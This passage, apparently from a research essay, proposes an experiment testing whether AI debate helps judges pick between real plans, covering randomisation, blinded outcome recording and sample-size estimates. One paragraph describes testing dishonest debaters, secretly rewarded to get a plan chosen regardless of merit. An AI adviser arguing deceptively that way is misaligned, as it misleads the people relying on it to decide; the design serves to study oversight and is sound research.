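A limited search found no experiment in which advisers debated real plans and researchers then observed the results. Hudson's toy experiments scored forecasts against outcomes without any debate, while the debate experiments didn't involve plans. The existing studies contain most of the parts needed for such an experiment, and a hospital group could combine them as follows.

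1. Choose small decisions that come up often and produce results within weeks, where the hospital would be willing to try either of two plans. Agree in advance how to measure success and how much safety, cost and speed each count.
2. Use chance to decide what each judge receives. One judge sees only the two plans, a second also hears from one adviser, a third reads one criticism of each plan, and a fourth reads a full debate. Each judge picks a plan and gives a probability that each would succeed.
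3. Toss a coin to decide which plan goes ahead, whatever the judge picked.
4. Have somebody who doesn't know the judge's choice record the result.
5. For each form of advice, compare how well the chosen plans did with how well the rejected ones did.

Including a single criticism without rebuttals would test whether rebuttals add as little to decisions about plans as they did to decisions about code. Researchers could use the judges' probabilities to score forecasts for whichever plan went ahead, even if the judge had rejected it. To study conflicts of value as well, they could let each judge set their own weights and score that judge's choices by those weights.

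Testing dishonest debaters would be harder. In an ordinary debate experiment, researchers can tell one debater to defend the wrong answer, but here nobody knows which plan is worse until after the debate. Researchers could secretly reward one debater for getting a particular plan chosen, regardless of its merits, and measure how much worse the decisions become. Or they could use finished trials whose results neither the debaters nor the judges have seen, assign one debater the losing plan, and know at once whether the judge chose well.

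The experiment would have to be large. Suppose judges without a debate pick the better plan half the time, and judges with one pick it 58 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 600 decisions for each form of advice. That assumes they can always tell which plan was better. If their trials are noisy and name the wrong winner 20 percent of the time, the apparent success rate with debate drops to

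0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548,

while the rate without debate stays at one half. The difference shrinks from 8 points to 4.8, and the number of decisions needed rises to about 1,700 for each form of advice.

No hospital makes that many comparable decisions in a year, but Wen and colleagues' set of 1,585 research pairs is nearly large enough. Researchers could run debates on pairs like these without trying any new plans, as long as they chose papers published after the debaters' training data ended. This would be the quickest way to test whether debate helps a judge choose between plans whose results she can't see. The test would provide less evidence about a plan to erase the old records, because no hospital would make that decision at random, and the judge's success with research ideas might not carry over.
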